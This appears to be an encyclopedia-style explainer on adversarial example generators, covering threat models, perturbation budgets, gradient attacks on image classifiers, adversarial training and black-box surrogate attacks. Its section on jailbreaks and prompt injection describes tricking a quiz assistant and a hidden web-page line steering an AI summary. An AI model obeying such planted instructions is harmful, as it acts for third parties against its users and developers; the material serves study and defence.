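# Adversarial example generators for language and vision models

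## What an adversarial example generator does

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. An adversarial example generator is a program, or another trained model, that produces such inputs. The textbook case is a photograph whose pixels have been changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list) mislabel it. An older case is spam that gets past a filter because the sender added innocent words, and a newer one is a request phrased so that a chatbot answers a question its developer trained it to refuse. The model being attacked or tested is called the target model.

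Attackers and defenders run much the same programs. A spammer uses them to get a message past a filter, while the filter's developer uses them to find out beforehand how many messages could get through. Developers also use generators for adversarial training, in which they add the generated examples, correctly labeled, to the model's training data.

Definitions of an adversarial example vary a little. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define it as a "modified testing sample" that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), whose twenty-year survey has the same title, add that the modification must respect some constraint. "Modified" fits a doctored photograph better than a prompt that an attacker writes from scratch,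 because the prompt has no original to compare it with. The broader definition, an input chosen for its effect, covers both.

### Poisoned data and ordinary errors

An adversarial example generator targets a model that has already been trained, and it needs to control only the model's input. In a poisoning attack, which comes earlier, the attacker inserts or alters training data, or tampers with the model's parameters, so that the trained model is faulty. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, such as a small white square, to some of the training pictures, and later adds the same pattern to a new picture to make the model output a chosen label. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data.

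An adversarial example differs from an ordinary error in that somebody searched for it, which may not be obvious from the example alone. Tekeste and colleagues therefore exclude natural shifts in the data, such as noise or a change of domain, and limit the field to worst-case changes made by an adversary.

Searching matters because random tests can easily miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so the system looks the same as one that never fails. A search aimed at the failure may distinguish the two, but it may also miss. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) concludes that a test with a fixed attack is informative only to the extent that the attack would find adversarial examples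 where they exist. A generator may find nothing because the model is robust or because the generator is poor.

### The parts of a generator

Any generator has a goal, a set of allowed changes, a feedback signal and a search method. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, give the standard formula for an attack that wants any wrong answer. With a single input it reads:

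maximise L(F(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, δ the change to it, F the model and y the correct output. The loss L expresses the goal as a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. The constraint defines the allowed changes by limiting how far the input may change to ε, the perturbation budget. The formula doesn't specify the feedback signal, which is how much the attacker can find out about L for a given δ, or the search, which is how the attacker picks the next δ to try.

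The same goal can be scored in several ways. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the probability of the true label from the highest probability among the wrong labels. If a classifier gives a picture of a cat 0.6 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", the most likely wrong label, the score is −0.3. The attack has succeeded once the score is above zero. For language models, there is no such clean number for "a reply that the developer forbids", so attackers use stand-ins. Vassilev and colleagues mention objectives that reward any reply that opens with words of agreement. These can fail because a reply may open that way and then contain nothing useful to the attacker.

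The search can be very crude. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake web pages that collect passwords). The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

### Propose, score, select, update

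*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes attacks on language models as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes one or more candidate inputs, scores them, selects the promising ones, and updates how it generates the next candidates. In the paper's search-based attack, a language model writes a new text after reading feedback on earlier attempts, and a second model gives the result a numerical score and a written comment. The program stores the best candidates and uses several of them to prompt the first model again. In the last step of the reinforcement-learning attack, the program instead adjusts the attacking model's weights to make it more likely to write the kind of text that scored well.

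People follow the same loop. In a competition run by Nasr and colleagues, over 500 participants typed a text into a web page, submitted it, and saw how the model responded. An automatic check showed whether they had tricked the model. Successful entries lost points for length, so competitors then shortened their best text.

The loop described for text also applies to attacks on image classifiers. If the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss, it shows, for each pixel, which direction of change raises the loss and how fast. The program proposes a small step in that direction and scores the new picture by its loss. There is only one candidate, so the program has little to select, but it trims any change that exceeds the budget. The next round starts from the trimmed picture. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack of this type, consists almost entirely of this loop. An attacker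 without gradients can propose random changes and keep those that raise the loss.

The loop works poorly when the scores are unreliable, so some defences deliberately distort them. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes one that leaves a classifier's labels unchanged but puts a discontinuous mapping between the true loss and the loss that the attacker observes, so a candidate that looks like an improvement may not be one.

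### Threat models

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows, and may change or query. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) groups these under goals, capabilities and knowledge, and defines two basic goals for attacks on a classifier C. An untargeted attack succeeds if C gives the adversarial example x_adv any label other than the true label y, so C(x_adv) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if C gives it a particular wrong label y*, so C(x_adv) = y*, which is one of 999 possible wrong labels if the classifier has 1,000 labels.

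Knowledge is largely a matter of access, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- White-box access: the attacker has the architecture and the weights, can observe the model's internal states, and can compute gradients.
- Black-box access with scores: the attacker can send inputs and gets back a score for every label or, from a language model, for every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one).
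- Black-box access to the final output only: the attacker sees a single label or a finished text, with no indication of how close the model came to a different answer.

Each type of access in this list gives the attacker less feedback than the one before. A gradient gives a direction for every pixel at once, a score only shows whether one candidate beat another, and a label alone changes only when the attack has already worked. Vassilev and colleagues add grey-box access for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. Jain and colleagues tabulate 65 studies on models that combine text with images, sound or video. Of these, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 grey-box, and the remaining 9 mix levels.

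Assuming white-box access can make sense even for a commercial model whose weights are secret. Vassilev and colleagues defend the assumption as a way to test a system against the worst case. It is also practical, because an attacker who cannot inspect the target can train or download a surrogate model, attack that with full access, and try the results on the target. If they work there, the attack has transferred. An attack also transfers if it succeeds on a task or in an environment it wasn't built for.

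An attacker may know the model without knowing its defences. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, and Nasr and colleagues argue that a robustness claim means little unless it has been tested against one. They also set no limit on the attacker's computing power. In their view, a defence offers no real security if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours, whatever the expense. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) instead counts computational effort as part of the attacker's capability, along with knowledge and constraints such as the perturbation budget. That suits a tester who wants to know how much computation an attack takes, which Nasr and colleagues deliberately leave out.

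### Perturbation budgets

For images, the budget is usually a bound on a norm, a single number for the size of a change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 norm, which is less common, is the number of values that changed. If three pixel values change by 3, −4 and 0 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the L-infinity norm is 4, the L2 norm is 5 and the L0 norm is 2.

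The tester's choice of norm determines which changes count as small. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Shifting every value by 4 is hard to see and gives an L-infinity norm of 4, but an L2 norm of about 1,552. Raising one value from 0 to 255 gives 255 under both norms. An L-infinity budget of 8 therefore allows the first change but not the second, while an L2 budget of 300 allows only the second.

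The norm is a proxy for whether a person would still see the same picture, which is harder to define. Real attackers often don't need to stay within a norm bound, as the cropped and blurred phishing images show. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) therefore argues that researchers who cite security as their reason for studying a set of attack rules should give at least one convincing real situation in which those rules apply. A norm bound can still be a fair way to compare models, but it is weaker evidence about what an attacker would do.

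### Why a pixel can change slightly and a word cannot

An adversarial example generator can change a pixel value from 120 to 121 and still have a valid image, but it can't make such small changes to text, because a language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary and a user can't type anything between one token and another. The model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and an attacker with white-box access can use the gradient to calculate how to adjust those numbers. The adjusted embedding generally doesn't match any token, so the generator has to replace it with the embedding of a nearby real token. This replacement may undo the improvement predicted from the gradient.

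Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable for this reason. These attacks also require a lot of computation. According to Nasr and colleagues, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a 2023 method, takes 500 steps of 512 model queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to optimise a string of only 20 tokens.

The other obstacle is that the number of characters changed doesn't measure how much the meaning changed. Inserting "not" into a sentence is a tiny edit that reverses its meaning. Conversely, Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack that draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. As strings, the drawing and the plain word have almost nothing in common, but they mean the same thing, and a chatbot that refuses one may answer the other. Tekeste and colleagues observe that attacks on large language models have mostly moved from small bounded changes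 to manipulating content, tools and the course of a conversation.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and their input gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a developer might train a quiz assistant never to reveal an answer before the player has guessed. A player who gets the answer early by claiming to be the quizmaster checking the answer sheet has jailbroken the assistant.

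In a prompt injection, text or images make a model follow instructions that its developer or user did not authorise. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a recipe from a web page, where the page's owner has hidden a line telling AI readers to end with the word "banana". The injection has worked if the summary ends in "banana". It is an indirect injection because the instruction was in third-party data and the user never saw it. Testers like such harmless targets because a program can check for a fixed phrase without judging the content. Nasr and colleagues used a target of this kind in part of their work.

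Prompt injections work because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare them to SQL injection, the decades-old trick of typing database commands into a form field. Their terminology also includes direct prompt injection, in which the user overrides the application developer's instructions, so injections and jailbreaks partly overlap. They are easier to distinguish by who is harmed. According to Nasr and colleagues, jailbreaks mostly concern content that could harm the public, whereas injections harm particular users, whose files or messages an attacker may steal, alter or delete.

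### Attack success rate and the sandbox

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker meets the goal within a stated number of attempts. The rate rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is about 41%. In the reinforcement-learning attack of Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model gets five attempts per session, and the session counts as a success if the best of them meets the goal.

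An attack's success rate also depends on who or what judges success. Checking a reply for a fixed phrase is easy, but another model often judges whether a reply is harmful, and adversarial examples can fool that model too. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand. Attacks cannot be ranked by success rates from different threat models, because those rates can measure different risks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine-learning systems that act in the physical world, gives the example of a hidden backdoor that produces a chosen action and a printed patch that only makes a robot worse at its task.

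Testers need a safe place to attack agents, which are language models that call tools such as a mailbox or a file store and take the results as new input. They use a sandbox, an isolated test environment with simulated tools and data in which a model or agent runs. One example is AgentDojo, which Nasr and colleagues used for their competition. When the agent stops, a program inspects the simulated environment and records whether, for example, a message went to the wrong person. Testers use these results to study how the model behaves inside the sandbox when its input is hostile. Breaking out of a sandbox is a separate problem that doesn't involve adversarial example generators in the sense used here.

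## Gradient attacks on image classifiers, 2004 to 2017

Attacks that follow a classifier's gradient come from computer security, where researchers tried them on spam and malware detectors before anyone used them on photographs. Between 2013 and 2017 they became the standard way to attack image classifiers. Testers still use the methods from those years, but the success rates and robustness scores from that period do not describe current models.

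### Spam filters

A simple spam filter is a linear classifier. It gives every word a weight, positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of ordinary mail. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and rejects the message if the total is above a threshold. Suppose a message scores 2.0 and the threshold is 0. If "meeting" and "attached" have weights of −1.2 and −0.9, a spammer who adds both words lowers the score to −0.1, and the message gets through with its sales pitch unchanged.

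Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, date the first research on such attacks to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues studied them in spam filtering. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek followed with a paper in 2005. Both groups showed that a few well-chosen changes could get spam past a linear classifier without making it much harder to read. Also in 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed that one machine-learning filter could learn which words to add to a message to get it past another, which made the first filter an early adversarial example generator.

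Real spammers were doing the same by hand and with simple tools. They misspelled suspicious words and added innocent ones, and in 2005 they began putting the whole message in an attached picture. Filter developers responded with fingerprints of known spam pictures and with software that reads text in images, which spammers then tried to defeat by adding random noise to the pictures. Biggio and Roli argue from this that developers should simulate attacks before they release a filter, since only reacting to past attacks can't stop a new one.

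In a linear classifier, a word's weight is the amount the score changes when the word is added, so the list of weights is the gradient of the score. A spammer who adds the words with the most negative weights is following the gradient. In a non-linear classifier, the effect of one change depends on the rest of the input, so the attacker has to recalculate the gradient after each step.

### Descending past a malware detector

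In work first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, gave a general method for non-linear classifiers. They assumed a detector that calculates a score g(x), positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious sample x⁰, the attacker solves:

minimise g(x) over x, subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

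Here d measures how far the sample has moved, and d_max is the perturbation budget. The program calculates the gradient of g, takes a step of fixed length in the direction that lowers the score, and, if the step has gone beyond d_max, moves the sample back to the edge of the permitted region. It repeats this until the score stops falling. The attacker keeps going after the score turns negative because the defender could catch a sample with a score just below zero by moving the threshold slightly.

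The descent can get stuck in regions without training data, where training did not constrain the shape of g. The path may end on a flat stretch where the detector still labels the sample malicious. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term, the mimicry component, which rewards similarity to known legitimate samples. This term makes the path less direct, so the attacker may need more changes to reach the same score.

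They tested the method on handwritten digits and PDF files that carry malware. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the digit attack made a support vector machine, then a common type of classifier, label an obvious 3 as a 7. On the PDF task, attacks on neural networks had little success without the mimicry component but worked very well with it when the attacker knew the model fully.

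PDF files also show why a budget must fit the task. An attacker can add content to a PDF but can't easily remove any without breaking the file, so the attack only adds. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, reports that early white-box attacks evaded a linear support vector machine with fewer than ten added keywords. They also succeeded against non-linear detectors, which earlier work had reported to be safe.

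### Photographs of ostriches

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that invisible changes to a picture can make a deep neural network misclassify it. Deep networks were by then setting records in image recognition, and most researchers had expected them to behave smoothly near the pictures they had learned, so that such small changes would not affect the result.

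They looked for the smallest change r that makes a classifier f give the picture x a chosen wrong label l, while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute. They replaced the problem with an easier one:

minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), subject to x + r staying in the valid pixel range

The first term keeps the change small, and the second is low when the network assigns the label l. The constant c balances the two, and the researchers searched for a value that kept the change small but still let the attack work. They solved the problem for each value of c with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses gradients from several past steps to choose the next one.

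"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reported a nearly indistinguishable adversarial example for every picture tried, on every network. One of the networks was AlexNet, trained to recognise objects in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. After small changes to the pictures in the paper's illustration, AlexNet labelled them all "ostrich", including ones of quite different objects. Over 64 examples, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 1.7 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

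Random noise did far less damage than adversarial changes. The researchers tested several classifiers on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.058 made one network with two hidden layers misclassify every training image, while random noise of 0.1 caused it no errors. In another comparison, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

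The result was surprising because networks that did well on new photographs also failed on tiny alterations of almost every picture. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, which are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, even though there is one near every picture. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which are everywhere on the number line although a randomly chosen number is practically never rational. They admitted that they didn't deeply understand how often such examples occur.

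"Intriguing properties of neural networks" gives upper bounds on how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a change in its input. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11 per layer, and the product of all eight is about 790,000, so a tiny change could in principle grow enormously as it passes through the network. The bounds don't prove that this happens, since the actual amplification may be far lower, but a small product would have ruled it out.

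*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, credits *Intriguing properties of neural networks* with starting the wave of research on attacks against image classifiers. Biggio and Roli accept this but object to treating it as the start of the whole field, because much of the later work rediscovered what security researchers already knew. *Intriguing properties* also suggested that depth was not the cause of the vulnerability, since plain linear classifiers on MNIST failed too, with average distortions of 0.062 to 0.14.

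### The fast gradient sign method

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used linear classifiers to develop a different explanation of adversarial examples. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, so its score is w·x. Adding a change δ to the input changes the score by w·δ. If each value can change by at most ε, an attacker raises the score most by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. This raises the score by ε·m·n, where n is the number of input values and m is the average absolute weight.

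A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the average absolute weight is 0.01 and the attacker changes each value by 8/255, the score moves by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Each change is invisible and contributes only about 0.0003 on average, but all the changes move the score in the same direction. If the score is the log-odds of a label, as in logistic regression, a drop from 0.5 to −0.46 lowers the label's probability from 62% to 39%, and the predicted class changes.

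Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same size and the attacker picks each sign by tossing a coin, the typical shift is about 0.017, which is 55 times smaller than 0.96. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs, which explains why a classifier that tolerates heavy noise can fail under a much smaller change chosen by an attacker.

A neural network isn't linear, but the attacker can treat it as if it were in the neighbourhood of one picture. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately:

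L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·∇L(x)

L(x) doesn't depend on the attacker, who therefore only has to make δ·∇L(x) as large as possible. This is a sum with one term for each input value, and under an L-infinity budget the choice for one value doesn't restrict the choice for another. The best choice is again +ε where the gradient is positive and −ε where it is negative:

x_adv = x + ε·sign(∇L(x))

The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient calculation, which takes about as much computation as one training step on the same image, whereas L-BFGS needs a long series of gradient calculations.

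With a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the method gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9% on MNIST. A maxout network, then among the best neural networks on the task, misclassified 89.4% of the examples, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, a budget of 0.1 on differently scaled data gave a similar network an error rate of 87.15%. A change of 0.25 is easily visible, but Goodfellow and colleagues defended it for MNIST because nearly all the pixels there are either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits. They changed the predicted label of an ImageNet photograph with a budget of only 0.007.

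### What the linear account leaves out

The linear account explains why simple classifiers have adversarial examples and why an attacker can do more with a larger picture. It fits badly with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a picture steadily along the gradient-sign direction, nearly any sufficiently large step gave a wrong answer. If direction matters more than the exact spot, an attack may carry over to other models that have learned similar weights. Training on random noise should hardly help, because the noise has no consistent direction. After such training, the maxout network still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples.

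The authors did not claim that the linear account explained every mistake of the network, and later measurements found more that it missed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes how to calculate exactly where a network switches from one linear piece to another along a line. Under the linear account, an ordinary picture and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece, but they did not, and the line towards the adversarial example crossed more boundaries than lines in random directions did. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, had already found that the best changes are less and less related to the initial gradient as the budget grows, and that some point partly against it.

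Other evidence supports the linear account. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) moved in a straight line from a picture to its adversarial example and recorded the network's raw score for the wrong label. The score rose almost in proportion to the distance, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, since the score may rise almost linearly along a path that crosses many linear pieces with similar slopes. The linear account is probably best understood as a good approximation over short distances. A later explanation is that networks learn patterns in the data that predict labels well but that small changes can reverse.

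### Projected gradient descent

If the gradient changes along the way, an attacker does better to take several small steps and recalculate it each time. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had turned the fast gradient sign method into such an iterative attack, and Mądry and colleagues made a version with random starting points their standard test. For an L-infinity budget of ε it works as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around the original picture.
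2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current point, and move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget: any value that has moved more than ε from the original goes back to the nearest permitted value, and any value outside the valid pixel range does the same.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times.
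5. Restart from another random point, and keep the most damaging picture from all the runs.

With a pixel value of 120, a budget of 8 and a step of 2, the permitted range is 112 to 128. If the random start puts the value at 125 and the gradient is positive, the first step takes it to 127. The second would take it to 129, so the program sets it to 128. If the gradient then turns negative because other pixels have changed, the next step takes it back to 126. The fast gradient sign method would have moved the value to 128 in one step and stopped. Under an L2 budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole change to the permitted length and keeps its direction.

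The method closely resembles the 2013 attack on malware detectors, which also used gradient descent and projection. Mądry's group studied how reliable it is. A neural network's loss has many peaks within the perturbation budget, so a search that climbs the nearest one might miss a much higher one. The group started the attack from 100,000 random points for each of five images from each of two datasets. The runs ended at clearly different images, but their final losses were similar, with no outliers.

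Madry et al. (2017) conjectured from their experiments that an attack that uses only gradients is unlikely to find inputs with much higher loss than projected gradient descent finds. An isolated peak in the loss could still exist, and 100,000 restarts would probably miss it if it were narrow enough. The attack also depends on usable gradients, which a defence can remove without making the model more robust.

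### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Projected gradient descent fixes the budget and looks for the most damaging picture within it. Carlini and Wagner asked how small a change could be and still produce a chosen label t. Their general objective is:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ)

The first term is the size of the change, under whichever norm the attacker has picked. The second is a margin loss, which measures how far the network is from giving the label t:

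f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z stands for the logits, the raw scores that a network calculates for each label before softmax turns them into probabilities. Suppose the attacker wants "dog", which has a logit of 3, and the highest competing logit is 7 for "cat". Then f is 7 − 3 = 4. It falls to 0 when the logit for "dog" equals the highest competing logit. If κ is 0, f stays at 0 as "dog" rises further, so the rest of the search can go toward making the change to the image smaller. With a larger κ, the search continues until the logit for "dog" is higher by κ, which gives a more confident wrong answer.

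The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. If c is too small, the search leaves the image nearly unchanged and the attack fails. If it is too large, the size of the change has little effect on the search. On MNIST, the attack rarely worked with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always worked but changed the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore used binary search to find the smallest c for which the attack succeeded. To keep the pixels valid without projecting, they wrote each new pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and searched over w.

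Carlini and Wagner (2017) compared seven loss functions and found that the size of the changes differed by a factor of about three between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the usual training loss and the one that earlier attacks had used. Its gradient was about 500,000 times smaller near the original picture than near the adversarial example. The constant c, which weights the loss against the size of the change, therefore has to be huge to start the search. Once the picture has moved a little, the same c makes the search pursue the target label without regard to the size of the change. The logit margin changes at a steadier rate, so a single value of c can serve for the whole search.

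Carlini and Wagner's attack never failed in their tests. On ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen target labels, the L-infinity version succeeded on 100% of images, compared with 2% for the fast gradient sign method. The iterative version of that method reached 99%, so most of the improvement came from taking more than one step, though its largest pixel change averaged 0.01, against 0.006 for the new attack. The gain was clearer under the L2 norm, where Carlini and Wagner compared their attack with DeepFool, an earlier iterative method that accepts any wrong label. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool needed an average change of 0.85, while the new attack needed only 0.17 to produce a specific wrong label when that label was the easiest one to reach. The new attack took longer to run, since the L2 experiments used up to 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, but no attack took more than a few minutes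 per image.

### How defensive distillation failed

Carlini and Wagner's main test case was defensive distillation, then one of the most promising defences. Distillation means training one network to imitate the output of another. In the defensive version, both networks are the same size, and the developer divides all logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax function. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The developer trains the first network at a high temperature, uses its probabilities as labels to train the second at the same temperature, and then runs the second with T set back to 1.

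In the original experiments on MNIST, the success rate of an existing attack fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner (2016) published a short reply the same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They slightly modified the attack from the original experiments and got the chosen wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

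Carlini and Wagner explain in their longer paper that, during training, the second network compensates for the division by making its logits about T times larger. When the developer removes the division, the large logits remain. In their copy with T at 100, the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. Softmax turns differences of that size into near certainty. With logits of 5 and 2, the second label gets a probability of about 5%, but with logits of 500 and 200, it gets about 10⁻¹³⁰, which is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer rounds it to zero. The gradient usually rounds to zero as well, so an attack that relies on it has no direction to follow.

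Defensive distillation did not remove adversarial examples. L-BFGS worked again once Carlini and Wagner gave it a better loss function. Their own attack uses logits, whose gradients do not vanish, and it succeeded on 100% of images from both MNIST and CIFAR-10 under all three norms. For a random target, distillation raised the average L2 change needed from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase is large in relative terms, but a change of 0.60 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values is less than 3 per value on the scale from 0 to 255, which is still very hard to see.

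Dividing the logits by T should also have fixed the fast gradient sign method, but it didn't. Carlini and Wagner wrote that they didn't know why.

### Adversarial training

Researchers also used attacks to generate training data. Szegedy and colleagues had mixed adversarial examples into the training set and got a small improvement on ordinary MNIST digits, but L-BFGS was too slow to make this practical. With the fast gradient sign method, Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new examples against the current model at every training step. They trained on the average of the ordinary loss and the loss on those examples. The error rate of their maxout network on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its error rate on ordinary digits also fell slightly.

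That test used the same one-step attack as the training. Mądry and colleagues found that with a large budget, networks trained this way learned to handle the narrow set of examples that the one-step method produces. These networks had no robustness to projected gradient descent and did poorly on ordinary pictures. With a small budget, the loss is closer to linear, so the two attacks find similar examples and one-step training works reasonably well.

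Their own approach starts from a statement of what a robust model should achieve:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, S for the set of permitted changes, and the average is over pictures x with correct labels y. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem of finding the change in S that most increases the current model's loss. The developer has to choose weights that keep even that loss small, which is the outer minimization. If the loss is small for every change in S, no attack limited to these changes can succeed. In practice the developer can only estimate the inner maximum, so the guarantee is no better than the attack used to estimate it.

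For each batch of images, the training procedure runs projected gradient descent against the current weights to find adversarial examples, then updates the weights to lower the loss on them. The update treats these examples as fixed, although the worst change to each image depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem implies that the update still lowers the worst-case loss if the loss function is smooth and the search finds the exact maximum. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, but the measured loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

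The table gives the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 for their two trained networks. All the attacks had white-box access. The L-infinity budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST, and 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
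| Projected gradient descent, strongest version tested | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |

An ordinary network with the same design scored 99.2% on clean MNIST digits but only 6.4% under the fast gradient sign method, so the gain was very large. The gain on CIFAR-10 was more modest. The adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly, but the strongest attack reduced this to 45.8%, fooling it on nearly half of the pictures it would otherwise have got right. The table also shows that the score depends heavily on the attack. Testing with only the fast gradient sign method would have put the CIFAR-10 score ten points too high. Both attacks and training methods have improved since these early results.

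Adversarial training reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean images by about eight points, from the 95.2% it reached with ordinary training. It also required much more computation, because the attack took seven steps for each weight update and each step needed its own gradient. An update therefore took roughly eight times the work of ordinary training, or about 41 times with the 40 steps used for MNIST.

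The networks had to be larger too. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made the layers ten times wider than in a standard design. On MNIST, the smallest networks gave every picture the same label when trained against strong attacks, although they could become accurate with ordinary training. The researchers explain that a simple boundary between classes may separate the pictures themselves, but the network needs a more complicated one to separate each picture together with all its permitted variations.

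The protection also didn't extend far beyond the budget used in training. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after the budget passed 0.3. No training could have helped beyond 0.5, because an attacker who can change each pixel by that much can turn every digit into the same grey square. An earlier paper had nevertheless reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, using only the fast gradient sign method as a test. Mądry and colleagues cited this result as evidence that testing with that method alone is unreliable. They thought secure networks were within reach, and they published their code and invited other researchers to attack both models.

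## Attacks without gradients and in the physical world, 2014 to 2020

Projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack both need white-box access to the target model, which a company can prevent by running its classifier on its own servers, keeping the weights secret and returning only answers. This proved to be weak protection, because an attacker can train a copy of the model and attack the copy, or work directly from the model's answers. It had looked reasonable while the known attacks on neural networks required either the model's internals or a large set of training data.

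### Attacking a copy

Szegedy and colleagues had already found in 2013 that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another network with a different design. To use this against a secret model, the attacker still had to collect and label tens of thousands of pictures to train a surrogate. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, removed this requirement by using the target's own answers as the labels. Their procedure has five steps:

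1. Collect a small set of suitable inputs, such as ten pictures of each digit.
2. Send them to the target and record the label that it returns for each.
3. Train a surrogate on these labelled pictures.
4. From each picture x, make a new one, x + λ·sign(J(x)). J(x) is the gradient of the surrogate's output for the label that the target gave x, and λ is a step size.
5. Add the new pictures to the set and return to the second step.

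The fourth step moves each picture in a direction that quickly changes the surrogate's output, so the new queries show where the target's decision boundaries lie. Surrogates trained on pictures made by adding random noise failed to learn. Each round doubles the set, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds. The attacker then runs the fast gradient sign method on the surrogate and submits the resulting pictures to the target.

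The first target was a classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service. The researchers uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and the service trained a network on them without revealing its design or weights. A surrogate that started from 150 other MNIST digits was 81% accurate, and 84.24% of the adversarial examples made on it fooled MetaMind's network. The researchers then drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and started another surrogate from these. It was 67% accurate, and 78.72% of its adversarial examples fooled the network. Evidently, a surrogate can classify poorly and still have boundaries close enough to the target's for the attack to work.

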